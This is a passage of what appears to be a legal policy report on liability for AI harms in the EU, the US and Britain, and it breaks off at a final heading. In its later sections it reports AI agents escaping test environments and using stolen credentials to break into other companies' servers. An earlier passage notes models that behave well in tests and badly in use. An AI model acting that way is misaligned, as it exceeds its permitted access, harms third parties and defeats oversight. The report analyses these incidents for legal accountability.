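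The directive makes companies pay for injuries that a necessary update would have prevented, though it does not require them to provide updates. If the firm had offered an update and Marta had carelessly failed to install it, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation. A company whose product was defective owes just as much if a hacker contributed to the injury. Marta has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new period.

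For AI, the most important defence may be that the state of knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, so a small firm cannot defend itself by saying it employed no cardiologists. In Marta's case the defence should fail, because running both versions of the model on old heart recordings would have revealed the problem.

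Knowledge that emerges after release also counts while the company still controls the product. A fault that nobody could have found in January may be discoverable by March, so the company has a reason to follow new research and reports of failures.

The case is harder if a model behaves well in tests and badly in use. The developer could argue that no existing test would have exposed the fault. Marta could answer that researchers already knew that models sometimes behave this way. Under the directive, the outcome depends on whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", and it is uncertain whether knowledge of the general problem would be enough.

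A company that meets every safety rule can still be liable under the Directive. Compliance is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, which is much narrower than the compliance defences available to some American manufacturers. A company is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, so it is unclear whether the Directive covers harm during internal testing.

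On these facts, Marta would probably win against the app firm. Her claim against the developer would depend on whether the court blamed the model or the way the firm used it.

### What room is left for sector rules?

The directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions. It also preserves special liability systems, such as Germany's for medicines, only if they existed on 30 July 1985. States may amend those systems if the changes do not undermine the directive, but the cut-off date means they cannot use this exception for a new AI liability system.

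Article 8(5) lets member states use or create sector-specific schemes to compensate victims who get nothing under the directive because nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent. If both companies in Marta's case went bankrupt, a fund financed by makers of medical AI could pay her. In the American vaccine scheme, by contrast, victims must apply to the fund before they can sue.

States can also keep liability rules that do not depend on a defect, including negligence and strict liability for operators. A country could make the operator of a driverless taxi pay for every crash while the carmaker remained liable for defects.

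Article 3 bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules on matters that the directive covers, unless it expressly allows them to. A state therefore cannot cap an AI developer's liability for defects, protect developers that pass an official test, or copy the American bar on design claims against vaccine makers. Sector rules can give victims someone else to claim from, but generally cannot weaken victims' claims against manufacturers.

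The state-of-knowledge defence is one of the exceptions. States may keep existing rules that exclude it, as Finland plans to do. They may also exclude it for specific types of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest, so a government could remove the defence for AI health apps and keep it for other software.

Some national proposals may already go further than Article 3 permits. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the requirement that a claimant face "excessive difficulties". They expect claimants to look for the most favourable country, and say courts may have to decide whether the change is lawful. The change would make little difference to Marta, whose difficulties with a general-purpose model should meet either test, but it could matter more for simpler software.

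### Which states are ready?

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany's parliament followed on 8 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) lists the bill's proposed starting date as 1 January 2027. As of September, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

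These delays could hurt claimants, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. If Marta's country is late, she might have to rely on the old law, which national courts would interpret in line with the new directive as far as they can.

### Industry's objections

In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, written for a Brussels think tank, Bauer and Sisto opposed the Commission's 2022 draft, arguing that standalone software cannot physically act on anyone, that bugs are unavoidable, and that companies can easily fix them remotely. The first point is weak because people act on software's output, as Marta's stroke shows. Easy repairs also make it more reasonable to hold a company responsible for a dangerous bug it leaves in place.

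Bauer and Sisto would have limited strict liability to critical software that can seriously harm consumers. Someone would then have to decide in advance which software is critical, and that is difficult for a model with thousands of uses. The directive instead limits liability by the kind of damage. A payroll program rarely injures anyone, so its maker will rarely face a claim.

Their concern about insurance is more persuasive. The Commission estimated that the changes would raise liability premiums by 25% on average, and insurers cannot easily price a general-purpose product whose uses they cannot foresee. Part of the extra premium would pay for losses that victims now bear themselves, so not all of it is a new cost to society. Bauer and Sisto also found that legal uncertainty reduces output in technology industries, but they measured uncertainty with broad indices of perceived legal risk,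 so we cannot infer this directive's effect from their finding.

They also warned that easier proof would effectively reverse the burden of proof, and that companies would settle weak claims to avoid revealing trade secrets. Legislators replied in the preamble that claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The final directive also lets defendants demand evidence from claimants, as Bauer and Sisto had recommended. Some pressure to settle will remain, because answering a disclosure order costs money even when the claim is weak.

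Removing the €500 threshold gives companies a reason to prevent defects that cause small losses to many people, at least where consumer groups can combine the claims. Bauer and Sisto wanted to keep the threshold because one small defect could otherwise lead to millions of claims. But a defect that costs a million people €100 each does €100 million of harm, and under the old threshold its maker would have paid for none of it.

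Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions of defect and causation. Much will depend on how courts interpret words such as "likely". The Commission must collect the main judgments in a public database and report by 9 December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on the availability of insurance.

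## Why did the EU drop its AI Liability Directive?

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to complement the Product Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to sue over losses that product liability leaves out, such as those of a company or of a person unfairly rejected by a hiring program. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, saying that governments were unlikely to agree on it. By then the proposal had few committed supporters, because it offered victims much less than the European Parliament had asked for and several governments still disliked it.

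### From strict liability to easier proof

In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the Commission, including Wendehorst, recommended that liability rules for new technologies vary with the level of risk. Anyone operating a technology that puts the public at unusual risk, such as a robot moving through a crowded street, should be strictly liable and might need compulsory insurance. People using safer systems should pay only if they chose, ran or maintained them carelessly. The group also wanted AI systems to keep logs. A company that failed to keep them, or refused to share them, would have to disprove what the logs might have shown.

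Parliament's 2020 draft, written by Axel Voss, a German conservative, was similar. It proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and capped damages for operators of high-risk AI. The operator was whoever controlled the system and benefited economically from its use, such as a hospital using a dosing program. A company that continuously supported the system remotely could also be an operator, unless product liability law already covered it. The law might therefore have affected developers mainly through their customers.

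The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) included strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems among its options. The Commission, which alone can formally propose EU laws, chose a narrower approach that left national rules on fault in place and tried to make fault easier to prove. It planned to reconsider strict liability five years after member states had put the directive into their own law.

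### What a claimant would still have had to prove

Suppose Elena applies for a job at a bank. A screening program gives her a low score, so no recruiter reads her application. She suspects the program penalises career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers. The AI Act classes hiring programs as high-risk, and its rules for them include checking the training data for bias.

Under the proposal, Elena could have asked the software firm for its records. If it refused, a court could have ordered it to disclose relevant evidence, but only if she had shown enough to make her claim plausible. That might have been hard with only a rejection email. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that if the firm ignored the order, the court would have presumed that it had failed in its duty of care, although the firm could have tried to prove otherwise. Courts could have made these orders only for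 high-risk systems.

The proposal's other tool concerned causation, which has two links in Elena's case. The firm's carelessness must have lowered her score, and the low score must have cost her the job. The Commission offered help only with the link between the carelessness and the score. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists what a claimant had to prove to get that help:

- the defendant had broken a relevant duty under EU or national law
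- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI produced
- what the AI produced had caused the damage

If Elena proved that nobody had checked the training data, and that this was reasonably likely to have affected her score, the court would have presumed that it had. The firm could have rebutted the presumption by rerunning her application without the career break and showing that the score stayed the same. She would also have had to prove that a fair score would have got her the job, which would have been difficult if fifty better-qualified people had applied.

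The presumption was therefore modest. Courts would have treated a reasonably likely link as established, but only after the claimant had proved almost everything else. For AI that was not high-risk, they would also have had to find the link excessively difficult to prove.

Neither tool would have changed what counts as carelessness. The proposal would have made careless companies more likely to face a successful claim, but companies that already met the legal standard would have had no new reason to do more.

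### Hacker's software regulation

Legislators paused work on the proposal until they had finished the AI Act in 2024. Parliament's legal affairs committee then obtained a study from Philipp Hacker, a German law professor. In the study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), Hacker criticised the Commission for exploring too few options and cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability.

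Hacker recommended replacing the AI-only directive with a regulation on all software. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies would not have faced 27 national versions of the rules. Covering all software would also have spared courts some arguments about what counts as AI. Elena would have suffered the same loss if a simple formula had rejected her, and she might have had just as much trouble finding out why.

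According to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, it is unclear how courts would have applied the directive's causation test to ordinary software, which the wider scope would have covered. Under the Commission's text, courts would have judged whether causation was too hard to prove by looking at features such as autonomy and opacity. Makers of ordinary software also lack the detailed duties that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, so they would have had less guidance on how to avoid liability.

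The other large change proposed in Hacker's 2024 study was to put general-purpose models in a new category of "high-impact" systems, subject to disclosure orders and a presumption of causation whatever industry used them. Hacker (2022) had wanted to apply the high-risk rules to these models only in specific high-risk uses. The new category would have added a form of capability-based regime to a horizontal law.

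For the most powerful models, the presumption would have applied when a developer broke its AI Act duties to evaluate the model or reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public). A developer that skipped required tests before release could have faced a presumption that this failure caused the harmful output. Of the proposed changes to the directive, this one would have tied compensation most directly to testing, although it would have rewarded only the tests that the law required.

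MediaLaws objected that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that the duty to reduce systemic risks meant little without an official code of practice. The EU published that code in July 2025, which partly answers the second objection. Foreseeing uses is still a problem, because a developer might have tested thoroughly whether its model would help with weapons but never considered how it would score accountants.

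Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* summarises several other changes proposed in the study that would have helped claimants and small firms. A claimant seeking disclosure might have needed to show only that she had suffered harm and that an AI system was involved. Elena could probably have shown both. Competitors could not have used this easier route, because they might have sued to obtain trade secrets. If a company failed to provide the human supervision that the AI Act requires, the court would have presumed that this failure caused the harmful output.

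Hacker also considered how companies should share the cost. One option was to presume equal shares for everyone in the supply chain, and another was to exempt small firms. The law could also have banned contract terms that stop a small firm from recovering money from its supplier. The Product Liability Directive generally allows such terms.

Hacker proposed the strictest rules for AI that the AI Act prohibits. The makers of such systems would have been strictly liable, or courts would have presumed fault and causation without allowing the makers to rebut either. For other systems, Hacker weighed the benefits of strict liability, such as simpler compensation, against the risks of more weak lawsuits and fewer useful products, and recommended further study. That left open the question on which the Commission and Parliament had disagreed since 2020.

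### Bertolini's single operator

The same committee's second study, by Bertolini, appeared in July 2025, after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Bertolini ranked four options from best to worst: strict liability for high-risk AI, a clearer fault-based rule for the same systems, withdrawal, and passing the Commission's text unchanged.

Bertolini expected withdrawal to produce a patchwork of national laws, but thought that passing the proposal would not have prevented one. Germany already had legislation on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. Judges would have found the proposal's presumptions complicated and gone back to familiar national rules, particularly those imposing strict liability. The directive would also have stood in the way of a better law.

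The proposal also fit poorly with some existing sector rules. It treated fault as breaching a specific duty concerning AI, whereas a court in a malpractice case must judge how a particular doctor behaved. A hospital patient might therefore have had to argue about both the AI Act and the doctor's conduct in one claim, under two different ideas of fault.

Bertolini's strict liability rule would hold a single operator liable. That operator could insure against claims, include the cost in its prices and try to recover what it paid from its suppliers. Claimants would not have to prove fault, so most of the disclosure rules and presumptions would be unnecessary.

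This is mainly an argument about compensating victims cheaply. Bertolini finds no evidence that Europe's product liability law has increased investment in safety, and attributes that investment more to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputations. Galasso and Luo's research on medical devices suggests that liability can have more effect than Bertolini finds, although it comes from the United States, where people sue more often. Directing claims to a single operator, such as a hospital, might also weaken liability's effect on developers.

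### The withdrawal and its causes

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Some members of Parliament wanted to challenge the decision in court, but the legal affairs committee voted against it on 3 December. The Commission left open the possibility of a different approach later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

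The Commission still blames national governments. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", where those governments negotiate (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Good evidence supports this account. At a meeting in November 2024, several governments, including those of France, Italy and Denmark, reportedly repeated their objections, complaining that the text was too complex for victims, and there were even calls to withdraw it.

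But the negotiations were still under way. Hungary, which was chairing the Council, had just circulated amendments that would have made the presumption easier to use. Poland, which took over in January 2025, wanted to continue. Voss, who was also leading Parliament's work on this proposal, had planned a committee vote for January 2026 and a full vote for February. The Commission gave up before Parliament had settled its position, though it may have been right that the talks would fail.

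Parliament might not have supported the proposal either. In May 2025 its internal market committee asked the legal affairs committee to recommend rejecting the directive, calling it premature and unnecessary. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted that opinion, argued that a new law would hurt business and that the EU should first see how the Product Liability Directive worked, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

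Others attribute the withdrawal to a change in the Commission's priorities. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. This is compatible with the official account, because a Commission looking for rules to cut would naturally start with a proposal that governments disliked.

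American pressure may have affected when the Commission dropped the proposal, but it does not explain why the proposal had so little support. Governments were already objecting to it in October 2024, before President Trump's election. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, has accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please Trump. This is somewhat plausible because the Commission announced the withdrawal on the same day that Vice President Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris.

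### What national law covers now

Without the directive, someone who suffers a loss that product liability excludes must rely mostly on national law. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the AI Act gives regulators, but not claimants, access to companies' documentation. Elena would need to use her country's discrimination law and whatever disclosure rules its courts already have.

A 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, shows how far existing law can reach. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the sources they cited supported this. The AI had apparently confused the publishers with disreputable firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*).

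Search engines are usually liable for other people's content only if they know it is unlawful and fail to act. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held that this protection did not apply because the summaries were Google's own content. Google was therefore directly responsible for false statements that harmed the publishers' reputations. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

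The publishers could not have used the Product Liability Directive, because they were companies complaining about their reputations. The AI Liability Directive might not have helped much either. A search summary would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the publishers could not have obtained a disclosure order. They did not need one, because the false statements were on the screen and the publishers were asking the court to stop those statements. German courts can order a company to stop making false statements without finding that anyone was careless.

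A claim for damages would have been harder, because the publishers would generally have had to prove that Google was at fault and that readers who saw the summaries had taken their business elsewhere. The court, LG München I, instead granted an interim injunction. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the statements, and the court also threatened its managers with detention. Google can comply by blocking those statements, without making its model more accurate about anyone else. The wider incentive to improve accuracy comes from the risk that other companies will bring similar claims.

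Google was also an easy defendant because it had both built the model and published the summaries. If a smaller search company had used Google's model, the same reasoning would have made that company responsible for the summaries, but would not have settled whether Google was liable too.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that a Berlin court has considered the same feature in a case with different facts. Courts in other countries may rule differently, creating the kind of patchwork Bertolini expected. But the Munich judges reached their decision without an AI statute, so general law can sometimes adapt before legislators do.

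### The argument returns

The dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had reportedly entered other organisations' systems during testing. In the October debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. She said that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently.

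The charger is an awkward comparison, because the Product Liability Directive will soon apply to AI companies in much the same way. Van Sparrentak's argument about testing is better, because a model that its developer has not released may fall outside that directive, and a company whose servers the model damages cannot claim under it at all. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), said that some legislators see this as a gap in the protection of both people and European businesses.

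Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She said that more regulation would leave European developers further behind their American and Chinese competitors. The Act gives the Commission some power over testing. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But parts of the Act are not yet in force, partly because of amendments that Kokalari helped get through Parliament.

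Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. He also thinks the withdrawal left victims with the same difficulties proving fault and causation, especially when an AI system acts on its own. Both points address Kokalari's claim that the Act is sufficient, but not her concern about competitiveness. A liability law could cover American developers that sell in Europe as well as European ones, so it need not favour foreign companies there. It might still burden start-ups more than larger companies, because they have less money for lawyers and insurance.

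The centre-right is also divided. Voss, from the same group as Kokalari, proposed international inspections in the debate, with compulsory testing before release, incident reports and liability requirements. Outside Parliament, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something like a liability act for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. His rule would depend on what a model can do, whereas the withdrawn directive relied mainly on a list of high-risk uses.

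Agius Saliba and van Sparrentak asked for different laws. The old directive would have helped some victims prove fault, mostly in high-risk uses, but done little about an experimental agent that attacks a stranger's computers. An act written for that case would need to cover models not yet on sale and damage to businesses, and to settle whether the victim must prove that the developer was careless.

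Liberals in the European Parliament have since turned to the narrower problem of chatbots that harm children. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) says that their group's November seminar on the subject exposed gaps in EU law. By early December the Commission had not proposed a replacement for the directive.

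## Which design are the United States and Britain choosing?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a liability statute for AI as a whole. Apart from special cases such as British driverless cars, people harmed by AI in either country must rely on the ordinary law of negligence, contract and product liability. That law already applies across industries, so a government that leaves it unchanged has in effect chosen a horizontal regime.

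The Trump administration prefers this approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI "czar" David Sacks expect existing liability law to work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). American legislators have proposed several alternatives, which differ in what they cover and what a victim would have to prove.

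| Proposal | What it covers | Who would pay | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Almost any software that informs decisions | Mainly developers | Negligence, broken promise or dangerous defect | In committee after introduction in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Hacking by AI agents | Developers and operators | Missing safeguards (developers), recklessness (operators) | Announced September 2026 |
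| CLAIM Act (US House) | Harm caused by AI agents | Developers | Strict liability | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| A5607 (New Jersey) | Chatbots | Developers and distributors | Strict liability | In committee, November 2026 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | AI that licensed professionals use | Mainly the professional | Developers keep liability for recklessness | Proposed 2025 |

### A product law for almost all software

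The broadest proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced as *S. 2937* (2025). It defines AI to include software that helps make predictions or decisions using machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods". A spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants would probably qualify. The bill therefore comes close to the rule for all software that Hacker recommended to the European Parliament.

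A claimant could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the product or warning about its risks. The claimant could also win by proving that the product did not meet an express promise, or that a defect made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict, so it would apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care", the same phrase that section 402A used in 1965.

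Under the bill, a product's design includes its testing, auditing, choice of training data and any unexpected abilities. The patient in the hospital dosing case could therefore argue that the developer had tested its model carelessly. But the patient would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The alternative might be a rival's model that makes fewer decimal-point errors, or a filter that blocks doses above the usual maximum.

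The text links this requirement to claims of careless design but does not make clear whether strict liability claims must also meet it. If courts decided that they must, the strict rule would add little to negligence, as has already happened in much of American product law.

Some of the bill's other provisions would help the patient. A court could infer a defect from the accident if such accidents ordinarily result from defects, and a tenfold overdose might qualify. A product that broke a safety rule would automatically count as defective for the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Complying with the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favour, so the bill contains no compliance defence.

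Developers would bear most of the cost. A court would have to dismiss the hospital from a claim under the bill if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the hospital had substantially modified the program or deliberately misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the hospital might have to pay instead and then try to recover the money. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, whereas the EU's directive generally lets companies divide the cost between themselves.

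This comes close to channelling claims to the developer, the company best able to correct the model. A hospital that expected a quick dismissal would have less reason to choose the safest program. The hospital might still face an ordinary malpractice claim, because the bill overrides only conflicting state laws.

The bill also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. Elena, the job applicant whom a screening program rejected, could claim lost earnings if she proved that she didn't get the job because the program was biased. The bill might help companies less, because its list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, even though its headings mention harm to businesses.

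In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin says that lawsuits would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind". The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings rely on the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots, although no court had yet held a company liable for such a death. This is a fair criticism of the findings as evidence, but legislators often act before courts have settled who is to blame.

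A larger weakness concerns accidents during testing. The bill's standards for dangerous defects and alternative designs both apply "at the time of sale or distribution", but many of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models.

### Agents that break into computers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system was looking for information it needed for a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar intrusions, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

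The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when nobody told an AI agent to break in. In Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Weil warns that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend that law and make developers and operators liable in both civil and criminal cases, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A Taiwanese news article, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable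 if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

Developers could be liable for risks they should have known about, so a company could not protect itself simply by not testing for hacking ability. Courts would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, with few precedents to follow. Murphy has also said that executives could go to prison, a threat that might influence even a company that could not pay damages.

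The bill would apply in every industry but only to one kind of harm. It is also partly capability-based, since a developer's duty depends on what its agent can do. A narrow rule is easier to write than a general one, but this one would not help someone harmed in another way, for example by an agent that sent their savings to the wrong account.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act covers more kinds of harm and is stricter. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

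A company in Hugging Face's position would then not need to prove what was wrong with OpenAI's test environment. It would still need evidence that OpenAI's agent caused the damage, and much of that evidence might be in OpenAI's logs.

It is uncertain how much support these ideas have. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at a hearing on 30 September to hold both makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly took a position closer to President Trump's and stressed competition with China.

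At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment does not by itself give an injured person grounds to sue, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a public promise about safety.

### Chatbots and professional advice

New Jersey's bill A5607 applies only to chatbots. According to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, it would require providers to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". Reasonable care would be no defence. On that wording, a user might not have to prove a defect either, which would make the bill stricter than the EU's directive. The bill covers businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that develop them, so a bank that offered customers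 a chatbot could be liable alongside its developer.

Users could sue for their actual losses and legal fees. Each breach of the bill's specific requirements, such as its limits on using chat logs for advertising, could also bring a $5,000 penalty. A committee approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one. In mid-November it was awaiting a decision by the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

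The bill would settle a question that courts have only begun to answer. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim proceed because it concerned the design of the chatbot app and not the ideas in its output. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, and other courts remain free to disagree with it.

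But the New Jersey bill would protect only users. If a criminal used a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the victim would probably have no claim under the bill. Coverage would also depend on how people interact with a model. The bill would cover a model that chats with job applicants but might not cover the same model if it ranked their applications in the background.

New Jersey's legislators are considering a fault-based rule too. Another bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, but companies that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

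Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would reduce developers' liability when professionals use their models. NBC News quotes Lummis as saying that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible" for their advice and decisions. Developers would have to be open about their models to be protected from civil claims, and would lose that protection if they acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. The bill would not govern self-driving vehicles, but it is broader than a rule for one industry because it could apply to doctors, lawyers and engineers.

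In the dosing case, the patient could sue the doctor but probably not the developer, unless the developer had recklessly ignored the decimal-point errors. That is reasonable if any competent doctor would notice a tenfold overdose, but harder to defend if the error is subtle or if doctors use the program because it calculates doses better than they do.

Galasso and Luo's study of damage caps suggests that hospitals would still have a reason to buy safer programs. Greater openness could help them identify those programs.

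### Federal law and the states

Most American liability law is state law, so each federal bill must also determine how much of that law to override. The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum and allow states to set stricter rules. New Jersey could therefore pass A5607 even if Congress passed the AI LEAD Act. The RISE Act could protect developers only by overriding state claims against them, as Congress did for vaccine makers.

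Other federal proposals would preempt (override) some state rules on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

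Much would depend on the meaning of "targeting". Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so the hospital patient's claim would probably survive. It is less clear that A5607 would. New Jersey could argue that A5607 regulates the supply of chatbots, not the development of models. A developer could reply that a duty never to injure a user would control how it trains its models. A state law that required specific safeguards against hacking would be easier to challenge.

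If Congress passed both of Trahan's drafts, states would lose some power over how companies develop models, and people harmed by AI agents would gain a new legal claim.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, combines similar elements in one bill. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would preempt some state AI rules but allow others that offer greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says that general state consumer-protection law might largely survive.

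A "light-touch" federal framework described in The Fulcrum would also let states enforce their own laws protecting children and consumers. It would not hold developers responsible when others misuse their tools, whereas the AI LEAD Act covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a plan that would put several states' AI safety laws into federal law and then preempt state laws. The plan allows liability for severe harms and would not give developers a blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI did not define a severe risk or turn the principle of liability into a workable standard. It also warns that Congress could remove state laws long before the tests and auditors meant to replace them exist.

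This danger is smaller for liability than for regulation. If Congress removed only AI-specific state laws, courts could still hear negligence claims. If it also restricted those claims before a federal replacement was ready, victims could be left without a legal remedy.

The federal proposals of 2026 were drafts or policy plans, and states continued to legislate. Developers therefore have to plan for several possible regimes. Ross Barnes, a consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects companies to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere instead of making fifty versions of a product. If that happens, one state could strengthen safety incentives across the country, but it could also impose costs on people who cannot vote there.

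### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

By late September 2026, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). California also sued OpenAI in November. A state can sue when each victim has lost too little to make a private claim worthwhile, which partly solves one of the problems in Shavell's model.

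Criminal prosecution for an accidental intrusion looks unlikely. When asked in Congress about the incidents, FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law, but prosecutors would still have difficulty proving intent.

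Civil claims are more promising. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at the September hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could provide accountability. A hacked company suing for negligence would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to control the agent properly and so caused a loss. It could point out that the test environment was connected to the internet when it should have been sealed. After the disclosures of July 2026, a developer would find it much harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

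The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because American tort law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A hacked company may spend heavily on investigating a breach and replacing credentials without suffering any physical damage, and it may have no contract with the developer. Strict product liability may not help either, because the developer had not sold or released the model it was testing.

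Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison supports stricter liability than he may have intended, because under the common law the keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Courts might extend this reasoning to AI agents, but someone has to bring the right case and then wait for the appeals. Ohm praised the flexibility of the common law but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

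The administration has meanwhile tried to pressure developers without new legislation. On 9 October, its new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they refused, Eastland reports. According to 葉, Ohm told senators that the law does not require AI companies to report when hackers compromise their most advanced models.

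### Is existing law enough?

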